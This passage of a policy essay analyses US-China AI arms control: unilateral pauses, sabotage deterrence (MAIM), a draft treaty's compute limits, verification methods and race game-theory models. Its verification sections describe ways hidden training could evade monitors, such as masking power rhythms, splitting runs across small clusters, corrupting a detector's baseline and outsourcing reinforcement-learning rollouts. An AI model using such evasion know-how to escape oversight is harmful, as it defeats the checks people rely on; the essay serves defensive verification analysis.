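A limit on training would be a much larger request. China would want something in return, and the obvious offer is access to chips, which Amodei's strategy rules out. A limit that preserved an American lead would also be worth less to China, just as the testing pause was worth less to the Soviet Union in 1961. His strategy therefore seems suited to modest agreements, such as exchanging test methods. For a larger agreement, the United States might have to release chips in stages as China kept its side of the deal, so that neither would lose much if the other cheated.

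American officials have also described the race in terms that leave little room for restraint. In September Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won it (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If both governments believe this, each would gain more by cheating successfully than by joint restraint, and no amount of patience would sustain cooperation in the repeated game. Winning is less attractive to a government that expects the winner to lose control of what it has built. It therefore matters whether Chinese leaders share the fears in the Qiushi essay, and whether Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed such fears, comes to share them.

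### Pausing first

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States pauses first to show that it is serious and then negotiates. The plan also provides for slowing China down if the talks fail. Lifland argues that a slowdown by the United States alone would not be enough, because he thinks many years are needed and the American lead is far shorter.

A real halt would be a better signal than anything American companies have offered. Critics at Fudan could point out that Anthropic released new models within days of calling for a slowdown, but that objection would not apply to a country that had stopped. A halt would also give up much of the American lead. If that lead is nine months and Chinese developers carry on at full speed, a six-month pause would cut it to three. Negotiations during a pause could also be slow, since the two governments took four months to get from agreeing on a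 dialogue in May to holding the first exchange in September.

Governments have sometimes moved faster. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days in 1963, but they had a draft that was almost a year old. An American government that wanted to try this strategy would be better off having a text ready, and ideally some sense of the Chinese response, before it stopped work. The pause might also set the United States back less than the example suggests if Chinese developers depend on American models to learn what is possible, as Soviet designers learned from the American Bravo test. Nobody knows how strong that effect would be.

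China would also have to believe that the Americans had stopped. Soviet weapons scientists heard for years that the American germ weapons programme had continued in secret, and Beijing would have similar grounds for suspicion, since the US Defense Department announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with eight technology companies to use their AI on its classified networks. Even a sincere halt might persuade few people in Beijing unless foreigners could check it.

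The least settled part of the pause is how it would end. The United States would resume development only if it concluded that China was determined to race, but a Chinese government that wanted to catch up could keep negotiating without ever refusing outright. A published deadline would limit how much of its lead the United States could lose, but it would also give China a date to wait for and American developers a reason to prepare for a fast restart.

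### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival states have reason to stop one another from building superintelligence, even without goodwill or an agreement. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that built superintelligence first might dominate every other, and that a state that lost control of it might endanger them all. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then openly attack power or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres.

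Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side gains by attacking because the other could destroy it even after a first strike. Under MAIM, neither AI power can gain from a bid for dominance because the other would wreck the attempt. They believe the great powers are already in this situation. Their strategy also includes controls to keep AI from terrorists and measures to strengthen the American economy and military.

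The parallel is weakest on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, when there is no doubt that the attack has happened. A saboteur must act before the rival finishes, on a guess about what the project will become. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that a project will bring disaster for it, s the chance that sabotage works, D the harm of that disaster and C the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage makes sense if

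psD > C

If s is 0.5, D is 100 and C is 20, a government will attack only when p is above 0.4. If it thinks the disaster would be ten times worse, it will attack when p is above 0.04. Higher stakes make the threat more credible, but they also make a government more likely to attack an ordinary training run by mistake.

A clear red line would reduce that danger. The paper focuses particularly on the point at which AI systems carry out AI research without people. But companies are approaching that point gradually and struggle to recognise it even in their own work, as Anthropic's uncertainty in November about its own threshold showed. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information. It would also have to find every important site. If a project could continue at any one of three data centres, and sabotage had an independent 80 percent chance of working at each, the chance of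 stopping the project would be only 51 percent.

Sabotage could also lead to escalation that neither side intended. According to a text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, AI-enabled cyber incidents amid such mistrust "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". American companies' agreements with the Pentagon add to this risk, since a Chinese attack on one company's systems might look like an attack on the American military.

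Two older episodes are closer to MAIM than the nuclear stand-off is. In 1963 Kennedy had his negotiator in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about stopping China from getting the bomb, possibly by force. Khrushchev wasn't interested, the United States did not attack alone, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. The sabotage did not start a war, and Iran soon replaced the centrifuges. The first case suggests that governments may hold back from attacking even when they fear a rival's weapon, and the second that covert sabotage can delay a weaker country's program but not stop it for good.

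The threat of sabotage also conflicts with protecting AI from theft. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to secure its models against intruders, and the better it succeeds, the less China can count on sabotaging them. If China expected that security to improve much further, it would have a reason to strike early. This kind of advantage for the attacker makes Jervis's security dilemma severe.

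MAIM is partly convincing as a description, because each government probably would consider sabotage if it thought the other was about to gain permanent control, but it is much less convincing as a plan. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and perhaps open them to inspection. These steps would make a mistaken attack less likely, but the two governments would first have to agree on red lines and let inspectors near their most valuable computers. If they could do that, they could probably negotiate a slowdown too.

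## How limits on AI training could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would need to know whether the other was training models in secret. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty of fifteen articles that sets out what checking this might take. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to put off building superintelligence, for decades if necessary. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The draft contains enough numbers to estimate which violations it would detect.

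### What the draft would limit

The draft limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
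| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would apply to training runs that use less computation than many existing models took. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Many large models are free to download and no treaty could recall them, so the ban sets a lower cap on training them further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and operations are easier to count.

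The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to move their chips into these facilities and submit a register of locations, types and serial numbers, which they would update at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Governments would restrict research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, improves AI chips or makes it easier to train models outside the declared facilities.

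### What a small hidden cluster could do

Training compute equals the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times utilisation (the share of that speed the chips reach in practice), times the number of seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 chips

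At 700 watts each, those chips would draw about 20 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The draft's thresholds are much lower, so much smaller clusters could break them:

| Chips | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
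| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Sixteen chips are too slow to matter much, but a thousand could finish a banned training run in a month. The draft's calculations assume lower-precision arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. Under those assumptions, every time in the table would be about 40 percent as long.

Scher and colleagues propose deadlines for finding hidden chip clusters, each set slightly before the cluster could complete a violation. By their figures, 1,000 chips need 11.7 days for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and governments should find clusters of that size by day 10. A hundred chips need 117 days, and the deadline is day 100.

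The limit on further training is ten times lower, however, so 1,000 hidden chips could exceed it in little more than a day and 100 chips in 12 days. This is a serious gap because a developer in a hurry would probably start from an existing model. The smallest clusters covered by the treaty might also take two years to find, although the treaty gives countries 120 days to register them all.

### Finding the chips

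Inspectors would have to find all the AI chips and check what the known ones were being used for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on network links, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, though much of the technology still has to be built and tested. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, also identifies workable approaches under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons.

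Baker and colleagues focused on training runs that use thousands of chips for months. Two thousand chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the threshold for the draft's ban. A system good enough for their purpose could therefore still miss a smaller run that violates the draft.

**Chip supply records** show who bought advanced chips and how many. Inspectors could also follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. The industry is concentrated enough to make this practical, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Sharing the records would reveal companies' customers, possibly including armed forces and intelligence agencies. Manufacturers and distributors already keep sales records, but there is no international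 register to collect them.

Records are weakest for chips that have left legal channels. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 100,000 of them were in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

**Satellites and power data** could help find a cluster that large, because big data centres need substations and transmission lines and give off a lot of heat. Intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with around 10,000 chips, but it is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and sites with fewer than 100 would be very difficult to find. Satellites are already available and reveal little that states can't already see about each other. But they are least reliable for clusters that would need about a month to complete a banned run, and their images don't show what the chips inside a building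 are doing.

A power meter might show whether a datacentre is training AI. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

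The most successful attempt to hide training went undetected in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a whole day. In small experiments, training an equally good model while hiding it this way also took 93 to 267 percent more compute. These results are encouraging, but all the power data came from a simulated data centre. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could also trigger false alarms.

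**Inspectors** can confirm that chips are at their registered locations and can visit suspicious buildings. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Inspectors could easily tell from the inside whether a building was a large data centre. But every such inspection would need the agreement of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed action on a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft relies partly on each country's intelligence services to make up for this.

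Inspectors would also see how a site was laid out and protected, so the draft allows less physical access at sensitive military and intelligence facilities. That might make the treaty acceptable, but a government that wanted to hide a project would probably choose one of those facilities. As of December 2026, no agreement gives either country's inspectors access to the other's data centres. The closest equivalent is the embedded evaluators who have begun work at Anthropic, and they are there at the company's invitation.

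### Seeing what the chips are doing

**Devices on the chips** could provide the most direct evidence. A chip could keep a signed record of its work or block any work that broke the rules. Such a record could expose a company's models, data and code, although a feature called Confidential Computing is meant to let an inspector run an agreed test without seeing them. Nvidia and other companies already build versions of this feature into their chips.

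Baker and colleagues doubted in July 2025 that these features would withstand a determined government, because individual researchers had defeated similar protections on small budgets. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws once a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The chips already in data centres are therefore unlikely to be much more trustworthy in December 2026.

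Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because inspectors can choose their own hardware and fit it to existing chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and trained a program to recognise the electrical pattern of permitted work and raise an alarm at anything different. Over a day of testing, the program caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds. The probe records only electrical current, so it exposes much less than a record kept by the chip.

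The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is very few for a single chip, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would produce around 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is little evidence for a rate, and inspectors could combine signals from many chips before acting. Still, the result shows that the detector is far from ready for use in a data centre. Kimpson used a very small model and didn't test an operator who adapted to the detector. The detector also depends on a good recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

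**Taps on network links** record what chips send to one another or to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre. The taps would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later ask for the original data, compare it with the fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. The fingerprints alone would reveal almost nothing about the data. The taps would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables unnoticed. The system is still a design, and the team expects a demonstration version to take a few engineers several months.

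**Re-running samples of declared work** tests whether a developer has described its training truthfully. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the data and code it used between them. Inspectors repeat the training for some randomly chosen intervals and check whether they get roughly the same result. Baker and colleagues trace the idea to earlier research, including a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit.

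Suppose a developer divides a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP into 10,000 equal parts and lies about 5 percent of them. If inspectors re-run 60 parts and recognise every false one, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The check takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less than two days on 100 chips, which is far less computation than repeating the whole run. Sampling can't detect work the developer never declared, so inspectors would also need sensors to confirm that the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were busy.

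Re-running also requires access to a company's most valuable secrets, including the model itself. Baker and colleagues suggest doing it on a small computer cluster that both sides protect. The inspectors would supply and secure the machines, while the inspected country would control what information left the cluster, perhaps allowing only a pass or fail result. This would ease the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The basic method exists, but the tests for faked records are incomplete, and both sides would have to build such clusters and learn to trust them.

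### People who might talk

**Interviews and whistleblowers** need the least new technology. Workers could report a hidden data centre, a false declaration or banned research, and interviewers could look for inconsistencies between their accounts. The draft would ban retaliation and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Workers might also reveal trade secrets or military information, so both sides would have to agree on what interviewers could ask. Although the methods are old, countries have not agreed on an international programme for AI workers.

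Large projects are easier to expose because more people know about them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, not counting staff at Microsoft. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent. For a project with 20 people, it would be 18 percent.

Such calculations can be unreliable. The Soviet biological weapons programme had some 65,000 staff and still stayed largely hidden for more than a decade. AI companies that automate their research may be harder still to check, because they need fewer staff and so have fewer people who could report them.

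### What happens after a discovery

Under the draft, a country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. Given credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, any member could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, use military force against it. The others would promise not to retaliate if the action was limited to stopping the project.

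This resembles the threat in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that agreed thresholds and inspections come first. It seems very unlikely that a nuclear power would accept a strike on its territory because it had signed such a promise. A country leaving the treaty would also have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger chip clusters. A government leaving in order to race would be unlikely to comply, and the draft acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

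### When counting operations is not enough

Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²² after three years, and 16 chips could train it in 67 days instead of five years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

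This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. That is few enough to monitor, but research is probably still the hardest to check of all the activities the draft would ban. A small group working on a new method might need only ordinary computers, and researchers could test many ideas in runs too small to need approval.

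A developer could also spread one training run across many small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips would have just over 1,000 chips in total, enough to complete a banned run in a month if splitting the work didn't slow it down. Slower connections do make such training less efficient, but the methods are improving. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research into distributed training. Satellites would be little help in detecting it. Chip records and whistleblowers would be more useful, since someone still has to obtain the chips and coordinate the work.

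Reinforcement learning is also difficult to count. A model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The draft treats this as training, but generating the attempts is much the same work as answering customers' questions, so sensors might not recognise it as training. The draft's definitions also leave unclear whether the operations used for the attempts count. If the attempts took 80 percent of the compute and nobody counted them, a run recorded as 10²³ FLOP would have used 5 × 10²³. The AI Futures Project points out that a company could have another firm generate the attempts and send back the results.

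Research by existing AI models is the hardest case to check. A model can suggest better algorithms, write code and analyse small experiments without anyone starting a large training run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially in this way. That judgement is now out of date, because Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. A treaty written today would have to control how companies use their models as well as how they train them, which, according to the draft, would require more invasive checks.

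The AI Futures Project has suggested two possible rules for American companies. The first would require a company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The second would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors with access similar to an employee's could check how a company divided its compute. Under the second rule, they would also have to examine what the models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Rival governments would find that kind of inspection much harder to accept than monitoring by power meter.

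### Plan A's higher tolerance for hidden chips

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, recommends a different agreement, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), models improve quickly in the early 2030s, then development pauses in the middle of the decade, at about the level of human geniuses, for alignment research.

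The same summary says the two countries would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited sites. For every million chips in the world, 15,000 would be untracked. If one developer had all of them, it could reach the level of computation banned by the draft treaty in two days and 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months. This would fail the draft's standard, because Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

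Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips while open development continues. A secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would compete against monitored projects with most of the rest, and would probably stay behind unless it found a much better method. Once the monitored projects pause, a secret project could catch up, especially if it had stolen one of their models, so the checks would need to be strictest during the pause.

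Plan A assumes that the checking technology will take one or two years to develop and that nobody could build untrackable computing power for about ten years. The 2026 prototypes make the first estimate plausible for power sensors, but less so for secure chips, for which the draft cites estimates of two to five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the scenario should probably have included more serious domestic regulation before the deal with China. Such regulation would also help with verification, because auditors could test the sensors and sampling in American data centres before asking China to accept them.

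## Where the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons holds and fails

Plan A and the draft treaty both borrow heavily from nuclear arms control. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe gave a reason to doubt that this approach can work for AI. Almost every weapon uses technology that also has civilian uses, and their article *Dual Use Deception* examines why states have managed to limit some of these technologies and not others.

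### Technologies that resist arms control

Vaynman and Volpe's answer depends on two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how far military and civilian development overlap, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly an owner could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they learn more secrets in the process when the technology is widely used.

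| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships between the world wars: limits without inspectors |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no limits |

One study graded 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. Five fell into what the study calls the "dead zone". The only agreement covering any of those five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated through its Biopreparat program.

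Space is the most useful case because the technology changed. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, since American officials thought they could recognise an armed satellite. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites were guiding both armies and merchant ships. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much.

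The theory fits these cases, but they are a weak test of it. In her earlier article with Coe, Vaynman credited better satellites for the first limits on missile numbers. *Dual Use Deception* instead credits a change in the missiles, which had moved into silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both changes happened in the same few years, so the case can't separate their effects. Vaynman and Volpe also graded each technology themselves, knowing how the talks had ended.

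They expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They suggest that governments limit what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. The November 2026 understanding that people should be involved in military decisions is roughly this kind of limit.

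This is a strong argument against a treaty on military AI but a weaker one against a limit on training. The study left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as microprocessors. AI is largely that kind of technology, so the forecast goes beyond the study's evidence. A cap on training compute would also apply to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell them apart. The largest training runs take place at a few sites, rather like the production of nuclear materials. But those sites may also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so inspections could still expose sensitive information.

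### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal saw that inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful nuclear plant from a military one. So it proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any country found running such a plant for itself would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant was for.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the new United Nations in June. It was the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added a condition that no country could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. Each side was asking the other to risk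 the sucker's payoff. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. They found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that the support can be shallow and partly cynical. They also think secrecy is likely to be important. The possibility of shallow support matters for AI because six executives and three heads of government have now endorsed some form of caution while giving up little.

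ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even when doing so would serve humanity. Both sides were reluctant, but timing mattered at least as much. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and a plan that froze the American monopoly while the Soviet Union opened its territory gave him little reason to stop. Beijing might likewise see little reason to accept an American proposal to halt AI training.

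### Chips and plutonium

The supply of advanced chips is the closest parallel to the uranium mines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, want governments to track these chips much as they track fissile material. Both are hard to make, come from a few large plants and can be counted, and a developer can't make much progress without them.

The comparison fails on verification, because accounting for all the plutonium sets a limit on the number of bombs, but an inspector who has accounted for all the chips still has to find out what they were used for. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and physics determines that figure, so it stays fairly stable. The draft treaty assumes that the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, the eight kilograms would fall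 to about 300 grams after three years. A bomb also uses up its plutonium, whereas chips that have trained one model can be used to train the next, and the finished model can run elsewhere.

Most power stations can run on uranium that is unsuitable for bombs. Chips have no equivalent, since those used to run a model for customers can also train one. The comparison therefore supports keeping a register of chips, but it does not suggest that a register would be enough.

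### Companies as rivals

Governments ran the nuclear race, but companies, which answer to investors and can't sign treaties, are running much of the AI race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for them. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe another firm caused, so it may as well try to win.

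The strongest objection to the comparison is that companies, unlike states, have a government above them. A law can bind every American developer at once, and a regulator can punish a company that breaks it without starting a race. In one model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. That contradicts Anthropic's view that the least careful developers would set the pace if Anthropic alone stopped. But such a commitment is hard to make credible, as Anthropic's removal of its own pause promise shows.

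The model also complicates proposals to cap compute. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but when there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap might therefore make AGI less safe if only two or three developers were left.

### Tests nobody can hear

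Training a model gives rivals no signal comparable to the tremor from a nuclear test. The public may not get a warning either. Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do before governments tried to control it, but BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that future technologies may not cause such visible harm in advance.

AI and nuclear weapons differ less in visibility than they seem to, because much nuclear inspection concerns inconspicuous work with materials. South Africa built six bombs without an acknowledged test. Power sensors and embedded evaluators might monitor AI training as inspectors monitor enrichment plants. The public alarm that nuclear tests caused is harder to replace. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, frightened developers but hurt nobody.

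### Copying and theft

Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow detailed information about the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium and did not test a bomb until 1949. A spy who copies a model's weights, by contrast, has the finished product. The usual reply is that the thief still needs many chips to run the model at scale, and that the copy becomes outdated as the developer builds better models. This is reasonable during a race, but security matters more during a pause because a stolen copy would stay near the state of the art.

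Theft also makes being first less attractive. A country that expects its rival to steal the result within weeks is funding both sides' progress, and it might do better to protect what it has before building more.

### Progress faster than diplomacy

Critics at Fudan University pointed out that AI could pass through several generations while governments negotiated. Nuclear technology also advanced during the Baruch talks, but more slowly.

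Some restraint has come within days, as in 1963 and 1991. Vaynman and Volpe cite research showing that states can cooperate despite uncertainty about a technology if the agreement lets them revise its terms. An AI treaty would need a revision procedure from the start so the parties could lower its compute limit as algorithms improved. But each revision would give the side that is catching up a chance to refuse.

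### The prize for being first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). He also called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2026). If he is right about the advantage, rivals in the repeated game would not sustain restraint, however patient they were.

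The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but this did not let it dictate to Stalin or stop him from building one. AI might give its owner a more lasting lead because, unlike the bomb, it could help design a better version of itself. *Against racing to AGI* argues that cooperation, and perhaps some deterrence, would secure most of the benefits of racing with much less risk.

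*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the dispute to whether the benefit of being first exceeds the risks of hurrying. If two countries think it does, both are likely to hurry. If they think the risks are larger, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so cooperation means building more carefully rather than not building at all. It also assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs about the danger. American and Chinese leaders may not, and the new dialogue would be a good way to find out.

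### A danger to the developer itself

A nuclear bomb mainly threatens the other side, although some physicists worried before the first test in 1945 that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That sort of worry is central with advanced AI, because a developer that loses control of its system may suffer along with everyone else. This should give rivals a selfish reason for care that nuclear powers mostly lacked. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory would also predict delay when the outcome is so uncertain, yet the United States and China have been speeding up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

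*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how this could happen even if every team understood the danger. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

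A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness, since dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

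s = μ/(en), or full safety if this comes to 1 or more

When two bitter enemies race and μ is 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of these races end in disaster. If both had taken full precautions, they would have been better off and kept the same chances of winning.

Knowing more usually makes this worse. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
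|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the third row, a leader with a capability of 1.8 might face a rival with 1.6. If each knows only its own capability, the leader thinks it will probably win and chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10 percent risk. If each knows both capabilities, the rival sees that it can catch up by abandoning precautions, so the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the risk is 80 percent. The second row is an exception, because open information is safer than private information when there is less enmity and little difference in skill.

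### When luck decides the winner

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. In the plotted case, which assumes high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, states gain too little by cutting corners, and those that discover a wide gap between their capabilities compete less.

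Their historical examples conflict on whether revealing a capability calms a rival. Khrushchev's unproven boasts about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s helped persuade the United States to build its own quickly. The truth would have been calming, since by 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. Their third example, in which they credit secrecy with preventing a race over South Africa's bomb, is weaker because South Africa had no close rival trying to build one.

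These results bear on how much AI developers should tell one another. The risk comes from learning how close a rival's capabilities are, and embedded evaluators could confirm that a company had kept a promise without revealing much about how close it is to its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can hinder agreements.

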